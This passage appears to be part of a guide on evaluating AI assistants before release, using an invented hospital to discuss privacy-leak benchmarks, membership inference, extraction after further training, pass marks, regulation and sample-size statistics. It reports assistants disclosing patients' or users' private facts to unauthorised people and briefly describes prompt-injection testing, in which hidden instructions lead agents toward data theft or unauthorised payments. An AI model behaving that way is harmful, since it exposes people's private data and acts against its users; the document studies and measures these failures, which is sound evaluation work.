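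To build the benchmark, Satvaty and colleagues trained Pythia models of several sizes on sentences containing labelled personal details, then swapped one detail in each sentence for another of the same type. In the easiest version, the replacement appears nowhere in the training data, while in the hardest it appears there in a different sentence, so the attack must detect the link between the detail and this particular sentence. Existing methods did poorly on single details, and the comparison with alternatives worked better for every model size.

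The benchmark has two main scores. One is the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random non-member, where 50% is no better than guessing. The other is the share of training examples the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 5% of non-members. Even a good result on the second score can be of little use to an attacker. If 10 of 1,000 candidates were in the training data and the attack identifies 40% of them, it flags four candidates correctly and about 50 wrongly.

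A low score, like those Luo and colleagues got, is weak evidence of safety, because the attack may be bad. Membership inference seems most useful to a developer who fine-tunes a model on a sensitive dataset, such as the records of an HIV clinic. That developer knows which records were in the data and can hold back similar ones as controls.

### Contextual leaks from documents, memory and tools

Tests of contextual leaks give the model information that it is allowed to use for some purposes but not others. ConfAIde (2023), an early test, asked questions about privacy norms at four levels of difficulty, and GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) tested agents in 493 scenarios where the model has used tools and must decide what to disclose. Such tests typically involve one secret and little other information, whereas an assistant with memory may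 hold hundreds of facts about a person.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts and about 45 tasks each, such as writing to a doctor or a financial adviser. A fact can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. The model receives all the facts and writes the message, and a second model checks which facts it revealed. The violation score is the share of facts that the model reveals in at least one task where they are inappropriate. A separate completeness score measures the share of necessary facts that it includes.

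GPT-5 had a violation score of 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% after doing all 40 tasks five times. A test with a single task per person would have made it look almost perfect. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each run, the repeated-sampling formula would give about 40% after five runs. The actual score is lower because some facts leak repeatedly while others never leak.

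GPT-4o had a lower violation score, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Instructions to protect privacy mostly made models share everything or nothing. These models are now old, and GPT-5 labeled which facts were appropriate, which may have helped its own score. Training can also keep leaks from accumulating this way. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to judge what each task requires and kept its violation score below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before the training.

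Ward staff would share the hospital's assistant, which creates more ways for it to leak private information. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests shared assistants in 265 workplace scenarios. In one group of scenarios, a hospital coordinator deciding how to discharge a patient needs to know whether the patient is stable, can walk and has help at home. Each fact has one label for whether the task requires it and another for which users may see it.

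Gupta and colleagues examined the notes an assistant collects before it writes its answer, so the recipient wouldn't necessarily see every leaked fact. With a single assistant and strong privacy instructions, GPT-6 Astra included in its notes 19.3% of the facts it should have left out, and Claude Fable 5.1 included 40.3%. A fact counted if it appeared in any of three runs. Claude also gathered more of the facts it needed, 98.7% against 90.6%.

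The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that tests using random codes as canaries can miss privacy leaks. The model passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is busy at ten. A random code in a patient's record is unrelated to most requests, so the hospital's assistant might leave out every such code and still tell the billing clerk which diagnosis explains a long stay. Some canaries should therefore be invented details attached to facts that the request requires.

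A privacy test that reads only the messages between agents can also show an improvement when overall exposure has risen. In a version with one agent per user, adding a shared memory cut the leak rate in messages between GPT-5.6 Sol agents from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strongest privacy instructions. But agents also wrote facts into the memory, where the wrong users' agents could read them. The share of restricted facts exposed to someone without access rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the instructions.

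Even the benchmark's labels are open to dispute. Human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the relevance labels and 80.6% of the access labels, and the automatic judges agreed with the human majority on 88.7% of decisions. These rates are too low for a gate with a limit near zero, so the hospital should write its own cases from its access rules and leave out any that its staff dispute.

### Finding personal data in the replies

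A tester who plants a canary knows what to search for. To find other personal data in thousands of replies, testers often use a detector, a program that marks names, phone numbers and similar details. Testers measure its accuracy by recall, the share of real personal data that it marks, and precision, the share of its marks that are correct.

Privacy Filter, a free detector from OpenAI (2026), is small enough to run on a laptop. On a large set of invented multilingual text, it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 94%, counted by token. On a dataset of medical consultations and legal questions, recall fell to 79.5% and precision to 41.4%. Precision fell partly because that dataset counts only details about the person asking as personal. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both figures to about 96%, so a hospital could greatly improve the detector with a modest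 number of labelled examples.

The card also reports that the detector found 92% of phone numbers that followed a clue such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those that appeared alone. It found 67% of personal details when the text spelled out the digits as words. A tester searching for a canary knows the secret and can allow for such variations, but a general detector has to recognise them without that knowledge.

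The detector's operating point is the adjustable setting that controls how much text it marks. Marking more text raises recall and lowers precision. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 300 replies contain a patient's details. A sensitive setting might flag 19 of them along with 70 harmless replies, while a stricter setting might flag 14 of them and five harmless ones. If the limit is zero, neither setting should decide the release by itself. The sensitive one would block almost any build, and the stricter one could miss the leaks in a build that has only one or two. The sensitive setting is better for screening, because staff would read 89 replies instead of 300 and miss one leak.

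The detector isn't a full test of privacy at any setting. Its eight categories include names, addresses and account numbers, but not diagnoses. If the clerk asks whether a named patient has HIV and the assistant replies "yes", the detector will mark nothing in the reply. It would also mark the patient's name in a proper summary for her doctor, because it doesn't take into account who is reading. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as an aid to redaction and recommends human review in medical settings.

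### What developers publish

Developers of open models often publish extraction rates. Hayes and colleagues list Google's reports on Gemma and Gemini and Meta's on Llama among those that use discoverable extraction, which usually allows the model a single greedy attempt. The rate measures how often the model completes the developer's sample of training passages verbatim. It doesn't measure what repeated sampling could extract, and it has no bearing on whether a product will show one patient's record to another patient.

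GPT-6 Astra's leak rate in office software was 4.3% without the confirmation policy (the instruction on when to ask for approval) and 4.5% with it. The policy cut the rate for the smaller models, from 15.4% to 8.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9.6% to 4.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, but each had a safe way to complete it. The rates measure disclosure through tools in these difficult situations, not leaks in everyday use or leaks of memorised training data.

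The same card accounts for repeated attempts in its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 known attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The average was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't leak rates either, because the attacks included destruction of data and unauthorised payments as well as data theft.

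Some published scores sound more relevant to privacy than they are. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives gpt-5.2-thinking a score of 0.966 in the "personal data" category. This is the share of difficult conversations in which the model stayed within OpenAI's policies, so it doesn't measure how much the model has memorised. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports that the model had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark that covers both exposing confidential information and deleting data. The figure doesn't separate privacy failures from other failures or show how often they still occur.

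### Leaks that appear after further training

A privacy test result from an early version of a model may not hold for the final one. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with three models already trained to follow instructions. They asked each model for the email addresses of 200 people at Enron, excluding addresses that follow common naming patterns. They worded the request five ways and drew ten samples for each wording. In a separate test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew.

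They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a question and the training favours those that score well. The models revealed far more after this training than before, even though the training set of 1,052 factual questions with short answers contained no email addresses.

| Model | Addresses recovered out of 200, before | After | Real addresses listed unprompted, before | After |
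|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

The usual warning signs, refusals and general ability, barely changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of the requests both before and after the training, and Qwen3-8B's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed within its earlier range. A gate that checked only these measures would have missed the change in leakage. A gate with a 20% limit on revealed addresses would have passed DeepSeek-V3.1 before the training and failed it afterwards.

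Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that the models were recalling addresses, not inventing them. When they asked for 100 fictional people's addresses, the models never produced any of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a very good guesser would get the arbitrary numbers in those addresses wrong. Real addresses from outside the training data would have been a better control. The unprompted lists are more convincing. About 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real both before and after, so it wasn't just making more and worse guesses.

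The training questions were also not as free of personal information as the paper claims, since its own example asks for a named person's birthday. Training a model to recall facts about obscure people might well help it recall their email addresses, while training it on mathematics might not. The study covers only Enron addresses. It also reports results for the version of each model that leaked most, which exaggerates the increase somewhat, but a rise from 31 addresses to 74 is still too large to dismiss.

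Further training can also increase contextual leaks. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that used whatever information it considered relevant without asking. Accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by 70% on average relative to the original models. When the assistant in the examples asked for permission first, accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. Fine-tuning on ordinary customer-support conversations reduced accuracy by 17% to 19%, while scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%.

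An extraction rate for a base model, the version before instruction training, therefore can't show that the finished product is safe. Testing the instruction-trained model is also too early if more training follows. The developer should run the privacy tests again after the last training stage. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own notes should repeat the extraction test as well as the canary search, because fine-tuning could expose data that the supplier's model had memorised but rarely output.

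## Where the pass mark comes from

The invented hospital blocks a build if more than 10 of 500 summaries contain an unsupported statement, or if any of 300 replies to unauthorised requests contains a canary. It has not yet given a reason for choosing ten and zero. A developer can base a pass mark on how much harm it will tolerate, how well people do the same task, the score of the version now in use, the system's longer record of scores, or a legal requirement. These approaches can give very different limits for the same system.

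### Tolerated harm

The most direct method is to decide how much harm is acceptable and work backwards. Suppose ward staff request 10,000 summaries a week, 1% of the summaries contain a serious error, and the clinicians who read them catch 90% of those errors. The assistant then makes 100 serious errors a week, and the clinicians miss 10 of them. In general,

uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − h)

where N is the number of summaries, e is the share with a serious error and h is the share of those errors that clinicians catch. If the hospital will tolerate T uncaught errors a week, the highest error rate it can accept is

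e = T / (N × (1 − h))

The table keeps the tolerance at ten uncaught errors a week and varies the catch rate.

| Serious errors that clinicians catch | Uncaught errors a week if 1% of summaries have one | Highest acceptable error rate | The same rate in a test of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10% | 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 2% | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 1% | 5 |
| 75% | 25 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.2% | 1 |
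| None | 100 | 0.1% | Less than 1 |

The pass mark therefore depends as much on how many errors the reviewers catch as on the tolerance. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the number of uncaught errors doubles, just as it would if the assistant's error rate doubled. Under the stricter limit suggested earlier for major hallucinations, 2 in 500, clinicians would have to catch three quarters of them to keep the number uncaught to ten a week.

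A catch rate of 90% is probably optimistic for a busy ward. Fan and colleagues' students needed five minutes per claim, so a summary with 20 claims would take more than an hour and a half to check at that rate. A doctor might work faster, but comparing every line with the record would use up much of the time the assistant was meant to save. Few wards could give routine summaries the two trained reviewers that Asgari and colleagues used. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a doctor may spot a strange dose just by reading the summary but would have to open the record to find that an allergy is missing.

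The hospital can measure its own catch rate by planting serious errors in summaries of invented patients and asking clinicians to review them at their normal pace. If they found 40 of 60 errors, the catch rate would be 67% and the highest acceptable error rate would be 0.3%. Even 67% may be too high, because clinicians who know they are in a trial will probably read more carefully, and the trial would contain far more errors than they normally see. The catch rate could also fall as the assistant improves, since the remaining errors may be harder to spot and reviewers may come to trust it.

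The strongest objection is that the formula can't justify the tolerance. It gives no reason to accept ten uncaught errors a week but not twenty, and the patients affected by the errors don't choose the number. Clinicians may not even agree on which errors to count, as Farrow and colleagues found. But every pass mark above zero allows some harm, and this method at least makes the hospital write down how much. The hospital should also write down the expected number of summaries, because if use doubles, the same error rate will produce twice as many uncaught errors.

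### Human performance on the same task

Doctors' own summaries contain mistakes too. If a model makes fewer, a hospital that blocks it for being imperfect leaves patients with the worse option. This is a good argument, but the comparison depends on which mistakes are counted. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the model would have done better than the clinicians on a pass mark based on hallucinations alone, but worse on one based on omissions.

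The hospital also has to compare doctors' own summaries with the assistant's drafts after clinicians have reviewed them. Suppose 0.5% of the summaries that doctors write themselves contain a serious error, which makes 50 a week. At 1%, the assistant's drafts contain 100. If clinicians catch 90% of those errors, only 10 a week remain, fewer than when doctors write the summaries themselves. If they catch fewer than half, more than 50 remain. A gate that compared doctors' summaries with the unreviewed drafts would block the assistant in both cases.

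The main weakness of a human baseline is that equal averages can hide different risks. Different doctors make different mistakes, whereas an assistant that misreads one type of drug chart may do so on every ward until somebody notices. Colleagues can also ask a doctor what she meant, and she may remember the patient. The baseline also depends on which people the hospital measures, so a hospital whose overworked staff write poor summaries would set a lower pass mark for its assistant.

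### Comparison with earlier versions

Once an assistant is in use, the hospital can require each new build to do no worse than the current one. Blocking a new build that is at least as good protects nobody, because patients get the old one instead. The hospital can run the same test on both builds and doesn't have to decide how much harm is tolerable. Because scores vary by chance, testers usually allow the new build to score slightly lower. Without that allowance, a new build exactly as good as the old one would fail almost half the time.

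Those small losses can add up. Suppose 98% of the current version's summaries are free of unsupported statements, and the gate lets each new build score up to 0.5 percentage points below the one before. If six releases in a row use the whole allowance, every release passes, but the score falls to 95%. At 10,000 summaries a week, that means 500 summaries with unsupported statements instead of 200. A team can cause this decline without intending to, by giving up a little accuracy for speed or lower cost at each release.

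The remedy is a fixed floor, a minimum score that every build must reach, whatever its predecessor scored. The hospital's limit of 10 bad summaries in 500 is a floor of 98%, so it would have blocked the first of those six releases. Comparing a build with its predecessor is still useful above the floor. If the current version scores 99.5% and a new build 98.2%, the new build clears the floor, but the comparison shows the drop. The floor also needs a justification, and the obvious one is the amount of harm that is tolerated.

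A developer can also set the pass mark by averaging the scores of several past builds, as Maiorano did, and subtracting a margin for normal variation. Suppose the last five builds scored 97.8%, 98.4%, 98.0%, 97.6% and 98.2%. The average is 98.0% and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, is about 0.3 points. Subtracting two standard deviations gives a pass mark of about 97.4%. One lucky or unlucky score affects this pass mark less than it would affect one based on a single earlier build. The rule is also good at detecting a build that has suddenly broken.

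But past scores only show what is normal for this system, and its normal performance may be bad. The margin also gives more erratic systems a lower pass mark. If the five scores had the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the pass mark would fall to 95%. And if each new score enters the average, the pass mark can drift downwards, though more slowly than when each build only has to match the last. This method also needs a fixed floor.

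### Can a privacy failure have a tolerated rate?

The harm calculation works less well for privacy. A clinician can correct a wrong dose before anyone acts on it, but once a billing clerk has read a patient's diagnosis, nobody can undo the disclosure. The catch rate is zero unless a filter or another person checks the reply before the clerk sees it.

One reason to tolerate no leaked canaries is that a random code in a patient's record has no legitimate use in a reply to someone without access, so including it can't be a reasonable judgment about what to share. A single leak also proves that the assistant can disclose protected text to the wrong person, and the next text it discloses may be a real diagnosis. Keeping 299 other patients' diagnoses private does not help the patient whose diagnosis leaks.

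The case against zero tolerance is that a build can leak nothing in a test and still leak in use. The build described earlier, which leaks a canary in 0.1% of unauthorised requests, would probably pass a test of 300 requests but fail one of 3,000. The strictness of the limit therefore depends on the number of requests, and a team that wants to pass has a reason to send fewer. The team could also pass by cutting the assistant off from records that doctors need, but the hospital's separate requirement for usable summaries guards against that. The hospital should keep the limit of zero, but fix the number of requests in advance and state the leak rate that the test could miss.

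A tolerated error rate makes more sense for contextual misjudgements. If the assistant tells a physiotherapist about a patient's depression when she asks why he has missed his exercises, some staff would consider this relevant and others would call it a leak. Gupta and colleagues' annotators also disputed some of the labels for who could see a fact. A limit of zero could let one grader's opinion block a release. It would also encourage developers to make the assistant withhold too much, and on a ward someone can be injured because staff weren't told a fact.

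Yet a tolerated rate still allows some breaches of patients' privacy. If staff make 2,000 requests a week in which the assistant could share too much, a 1% limit allows 20 improper disclosures a week. If the same few facts leak repeatedly, as in the CIMemories tests, an average of 1% could mean almost no risk for most patients and a high risk for a few. A rate also counts a disclosed HIV diagnosis the same as a disclosed dentist's appointment.

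The hospital can set different pass marks for different kinds of cases. Before the test, its staff could pick out the cases where the access rules are clear and a failure would cause serious harm, such as telling the billing clerk about a patient's HIV status, and allow no failures on those. They could set a maximum failure rate for the disputed cases and also limit the number of failures involving any one patient.

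### Laws, standards and official guidance

If the law sets the pass mark, the developer can't lower it when a launch is late, and patients and regulators get some say in how much risk is acceptable. The main objection is that one number can't suit every use, and a developer may treat the legal minimum as good enough. The EU and Singapore mostly leave the number to the developer, while China has a standard with a specific figure.

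**The EU's AI Act.** The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so a pass mark chosen after the results are known would not comply. The article sets no figure for hallucination or privacy, and requires only that someone has judged the remaining risk "to be acceptable". A provider could use any of the justifications above and still meet the wording on thresholds, provided the threshold suited the intended use.

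These rules don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to apply the law. Those standards may eventually give more detail on thresholds. Article 9 also covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and an assistant that only summarises notes may not be one.

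**EU data protection law.** The GDPR already applies, but it doesn't set a maximum leak rate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has addressed the narrower question of when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, to be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used. A model that misses this standard can still be legal, but the developer must comply with the GDPR for the model itself. The standard doesn't cover contextual leaks, because it concerns training data and the hospital's assistant reads patients' records directly.

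Under the opinion, authorities should consider who can use the model, and they may expect more testing of a public model than of one available only to a company's employees. The opinion also says that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Authorities should look for records of who tested the model, how, and with what results. They may find that a developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance if they can't confirm that it took effective measures to make the model anonymous.

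The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, add some detail on what "insignificant" means. The likelihood of identifying someone must be insignificant for each individual in the dataset, though it doesn't have to be zero, and an attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person. A low average extraction rate is therefore not enough, because a model that completes 0.01% of 100,000 personal passages has still leaked ten of them.

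In another example from the draft, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of the inferences is right. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful attack. By the same reasoning, the membership attack described earlier, which flagged four people correctly and about 50 wrongly, would probably not identify anyone with enough confidence. The board warns developers not to assume that nobody would be motivated to try, and its list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, partners, friends and neighbours, all of whom a hospital has to worry about. Consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*.

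*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) comes closer to describing a release gate. It recommends evaluating the risks that remain after safeguards, to check that they fall within "acceptable thresholds" and to decide whether a system is ready for deployment. The EDPB commissioned the report, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position.

**China.** The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to generative AI services offered to the public. The standard is recommended, as "GB/T" indicates, but it supports the official process for registering such services. It requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 types of risk, ranging from inciting subversion of the state to infringing people's privacy.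 The US research centre CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition between its AI companies.

For general accuracy, the standard only calls for providers to use technical measures to reduce errors. But the 31 risks include content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge in services such as medical information, so some hallucinations would count towards the 90%. An invented allergy presumably would not count if it contradicted only the patient's record.

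In the test described in an appendix, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and randomly selects at least 1,000 for people to grade. It also selects at least 1,000 for keyword or software checks, and the 90% pass rate applies to both sets. The appendix includes separate refusal tests, each with a bank of at least 500 questions and a random sample of at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The second limit matches the invented hospital's requirement of usable replies to 475 of 500 requests.

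The 90% figure would be a poor pass mark for privacy because it combines all the risks. The question bank needs only 20 questions on privacy and 20 on personal information. If a bank of 2,000 had just that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of the 40. A model could fail all of these and still score about 98% by passing everything else. The questions deliberately cover risky subjects, so a 10% failure rate on the test doesn't imply 10% in ordinary use, but the hospital would still need a separate limit for privacy.

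Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published version 1.0 of its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, in January 2026. The kit covers hallucination, data leakage and three other risks. It recommends that developers choose thresholds before testing and treat them as a "passing mark". It rejects a universal figure because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries, so each organisation has to set its own.

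The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives rough test-set sizes of at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. It recommends no public benchmark for data leakage, because the test depends on which sensitive data the product can reach. It also describes a companion tool that grades products from A to E, including on data disclosure. These grades are only tracked scores until the organisation decides which ones will block a release.

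## How many test cases a pass requires

The hypothetical hospital's gate tests only 500 summaries, while the wards will request 10,000 a week, so a bad build can pass by luck. The true error rate is the share of summaries the assistant would get wrong over a very long run of similar requests. That rate could still be above 2% even if the build scores 2% on the test.

The hospital can work out how likely such an accident is before it runs the test. The basic calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. (Grader errors need the separate correction described earlier.)

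### No failures allowed

If a system fails each case with probability p, it gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the tester needs a test that a system failing at rate p would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, n must be at least 299, and all 299 cases must pass. For a rate of 0.1%, n must be at least 2,995, the same number as in the earlier calculation of how often to sample for a leaked secret.

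*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule of three, the shortcut for this calculation, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After n cases without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

The hospital's privacy test allows no leaks in 300 unauthorised requests, so a pass shows a leak rate below 1%. If people later make 3,000 such requests, there could still be up to 30 leaks. The AI Verify Foundation suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but 50 clean results show only that the rate is below about 6%, and 30 show only that it is below about 10%.

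*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests whether a system reads every event in a very long input correctly, and uses 299 inputs to show 99% reliability. All 299 must pass, because with a single failure the result supports only 98.4%. A test that allows one failure and still shows 99% needs 473 inputs. The tester has to choose between 299 and 473 beforehand, because adding inputs after seeing a failure among the 299 gives the system a second chance to pass.

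### Some failures allowed

Suppose a gate has 200 cases and allows at most 4 failures, or 2%. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures:

P(pass) = Σ C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 200. The table gives the results, along with those for three larger tests.

| True failure rate | At most 4 of 200 | At most 10 of 500 | At most 4 of 500 | At most 9 of 530 |
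|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99% | 44% | 96% |
| 2% | 63% | 58% | 3% | 38% |
| 3% | 28% | 11% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 4% | 10% | 1% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |

With 200 cases, a system with a true failure rate of 4%, twice what is tolerated, passes one time in ten, and one that fails at 3% passes more than a quarter of the time. A result of 4 failures in 200 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.5%. The hospital's own gate, at most 10 failures in 500, stops bad builds more reliably, but passing it still doesn't show that the true rate is below 2%. To show that with 95% confidence, the hospital could allow only 4 failures in 500. It would then block a build with a true rate of 1%, half of what it tolerates, more often than not.

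Factories have long had the same problem when they inspect a sample from a batch of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the standard solution, a curve showing the chance of accepting a batch at each defect rate. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains that the user sets an acceptable defect rate and a rejectable one, then decides how much risk to take of wrongly blocking a batch at the acceptable rate or wrongly passing one at the rejectable rate.

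Suppose the hospital wants at most a 5% chance of blocking a build that fails 1% of cases, and at most a 5% chance of passing one that fails 3%. A test of 530 cases that allows up to 9 failures meets both conditions. Halving the gap, so that the test must distinguish 1% from 2% with the same risks, roughly triples the number of cases to about 1,570, with up to 22 failures allowed.

The risks of releasing an unsafe system and delaying a safe one don't have to be equal. Kaur calculates the evidence needed from the relative harm of these two mistakes and the probability, before testing, that the system is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% (unsafe) or 0.5% (safe), the tester needs 915 cases without a failure to justify a release. This method is better justified than using 95% confidence out of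 habit, but it depends on the prior probability that the system is unsafe, which a team eager to launch may set too low.

### Error bars on small tests

Many developers report a score with an error bar instead of calculating the chance of a pass. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual method. If r is the rate observed over n test cases, its standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of r. For 10 failures in 500 cases, the interval is 0.8% to 3.2%. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

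Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula breaks down when no case fails, because r and the width of the interval are then both zero, and a system that passed just twenty cases would appear certain never to fail.

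Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. For 10 failures in 500 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. Their dispute with Miller is narrow, because they accept his method for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But their criticism can also apply to release gates with more than "a few hundred" cases, because the accuracy of his approximation depends on the number of failures as well as the number of cases, and a good build produces very few failures even in a large test.

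### Several questions about one record

Suppose the hospital's 500 requests covered only 50 patients, with ten requests about each. If the assistant misread one confusing record, it might get all ten summaries wrong, so ten results could carry little more information than one. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per record, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same record, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 10, the 500 requests are equivalent to about 263 independent ones if ρ = 0.1 (a design effect of 1.9), and to 50 if ρ = 1.

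The correction can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 school maths problems from a collection in which each template has many variants. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the shared templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

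The correlation was about 0.74 for maths templates but typically only 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software project, so the hospital can't use a value from another test, but it could estimate one from its earlier builds. On the coding tasks, Qiu used results from ten earlier systems to predict how much the other systems' scores would vary. The predictions were within 3% for a typical system as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

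Writing 500 separate records and asking about each once is safer, but the records have to be really different. If a language model generated all 500 from ten sample patients, the hospital would have Qiu's problem again. Repeated questions about the same records also weaken a result with no failures. In the extreme case, where each record always passes or always fails, 300 clean answers about 30 records show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, not 1%.

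### The same question asked again

A build may summarise the same record well in one run and badly in the next. Miller separates the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

K is the number of times the model answers each question. Raising K reduces only the second part of the variance, which comes from randomness in the model's answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against reducing the model's sampling randomness to get steadier scores, because this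 changes the behaviour being tested. Model graders add randomness too. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel mathematical proofs are, found that a grader based on GPT-5-mini changed its decision on 17 of 100 items between two runs with identical settings.

Repeating prompts also makes it easy to confuse the number of failing prompts with the number of failing responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many of these were harmful. The published figure therefore doesn't give the rate at which users would receive harmful responses.

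### Right on average and right every time

A single average can't show whether a system fails unpredictably or fails on the same cases every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested this with easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of four similar questions. At least three of four people had solved the original question in each family without tools. Eighteen models answered all 544 questions six times each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers.

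The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, 16 correct answers in total. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). This is 1 for six correct answers and 5/15, or a third, for five. The family's score is the product of the four questions' results, so one wrong answer among 24 reduces it from 100% to 33%.

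The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows what the 16-answer score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
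| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer must be right. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict score inevitably widens the gap somewhat. The models still scored much higher than the figures in the last column because their failures clustered on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

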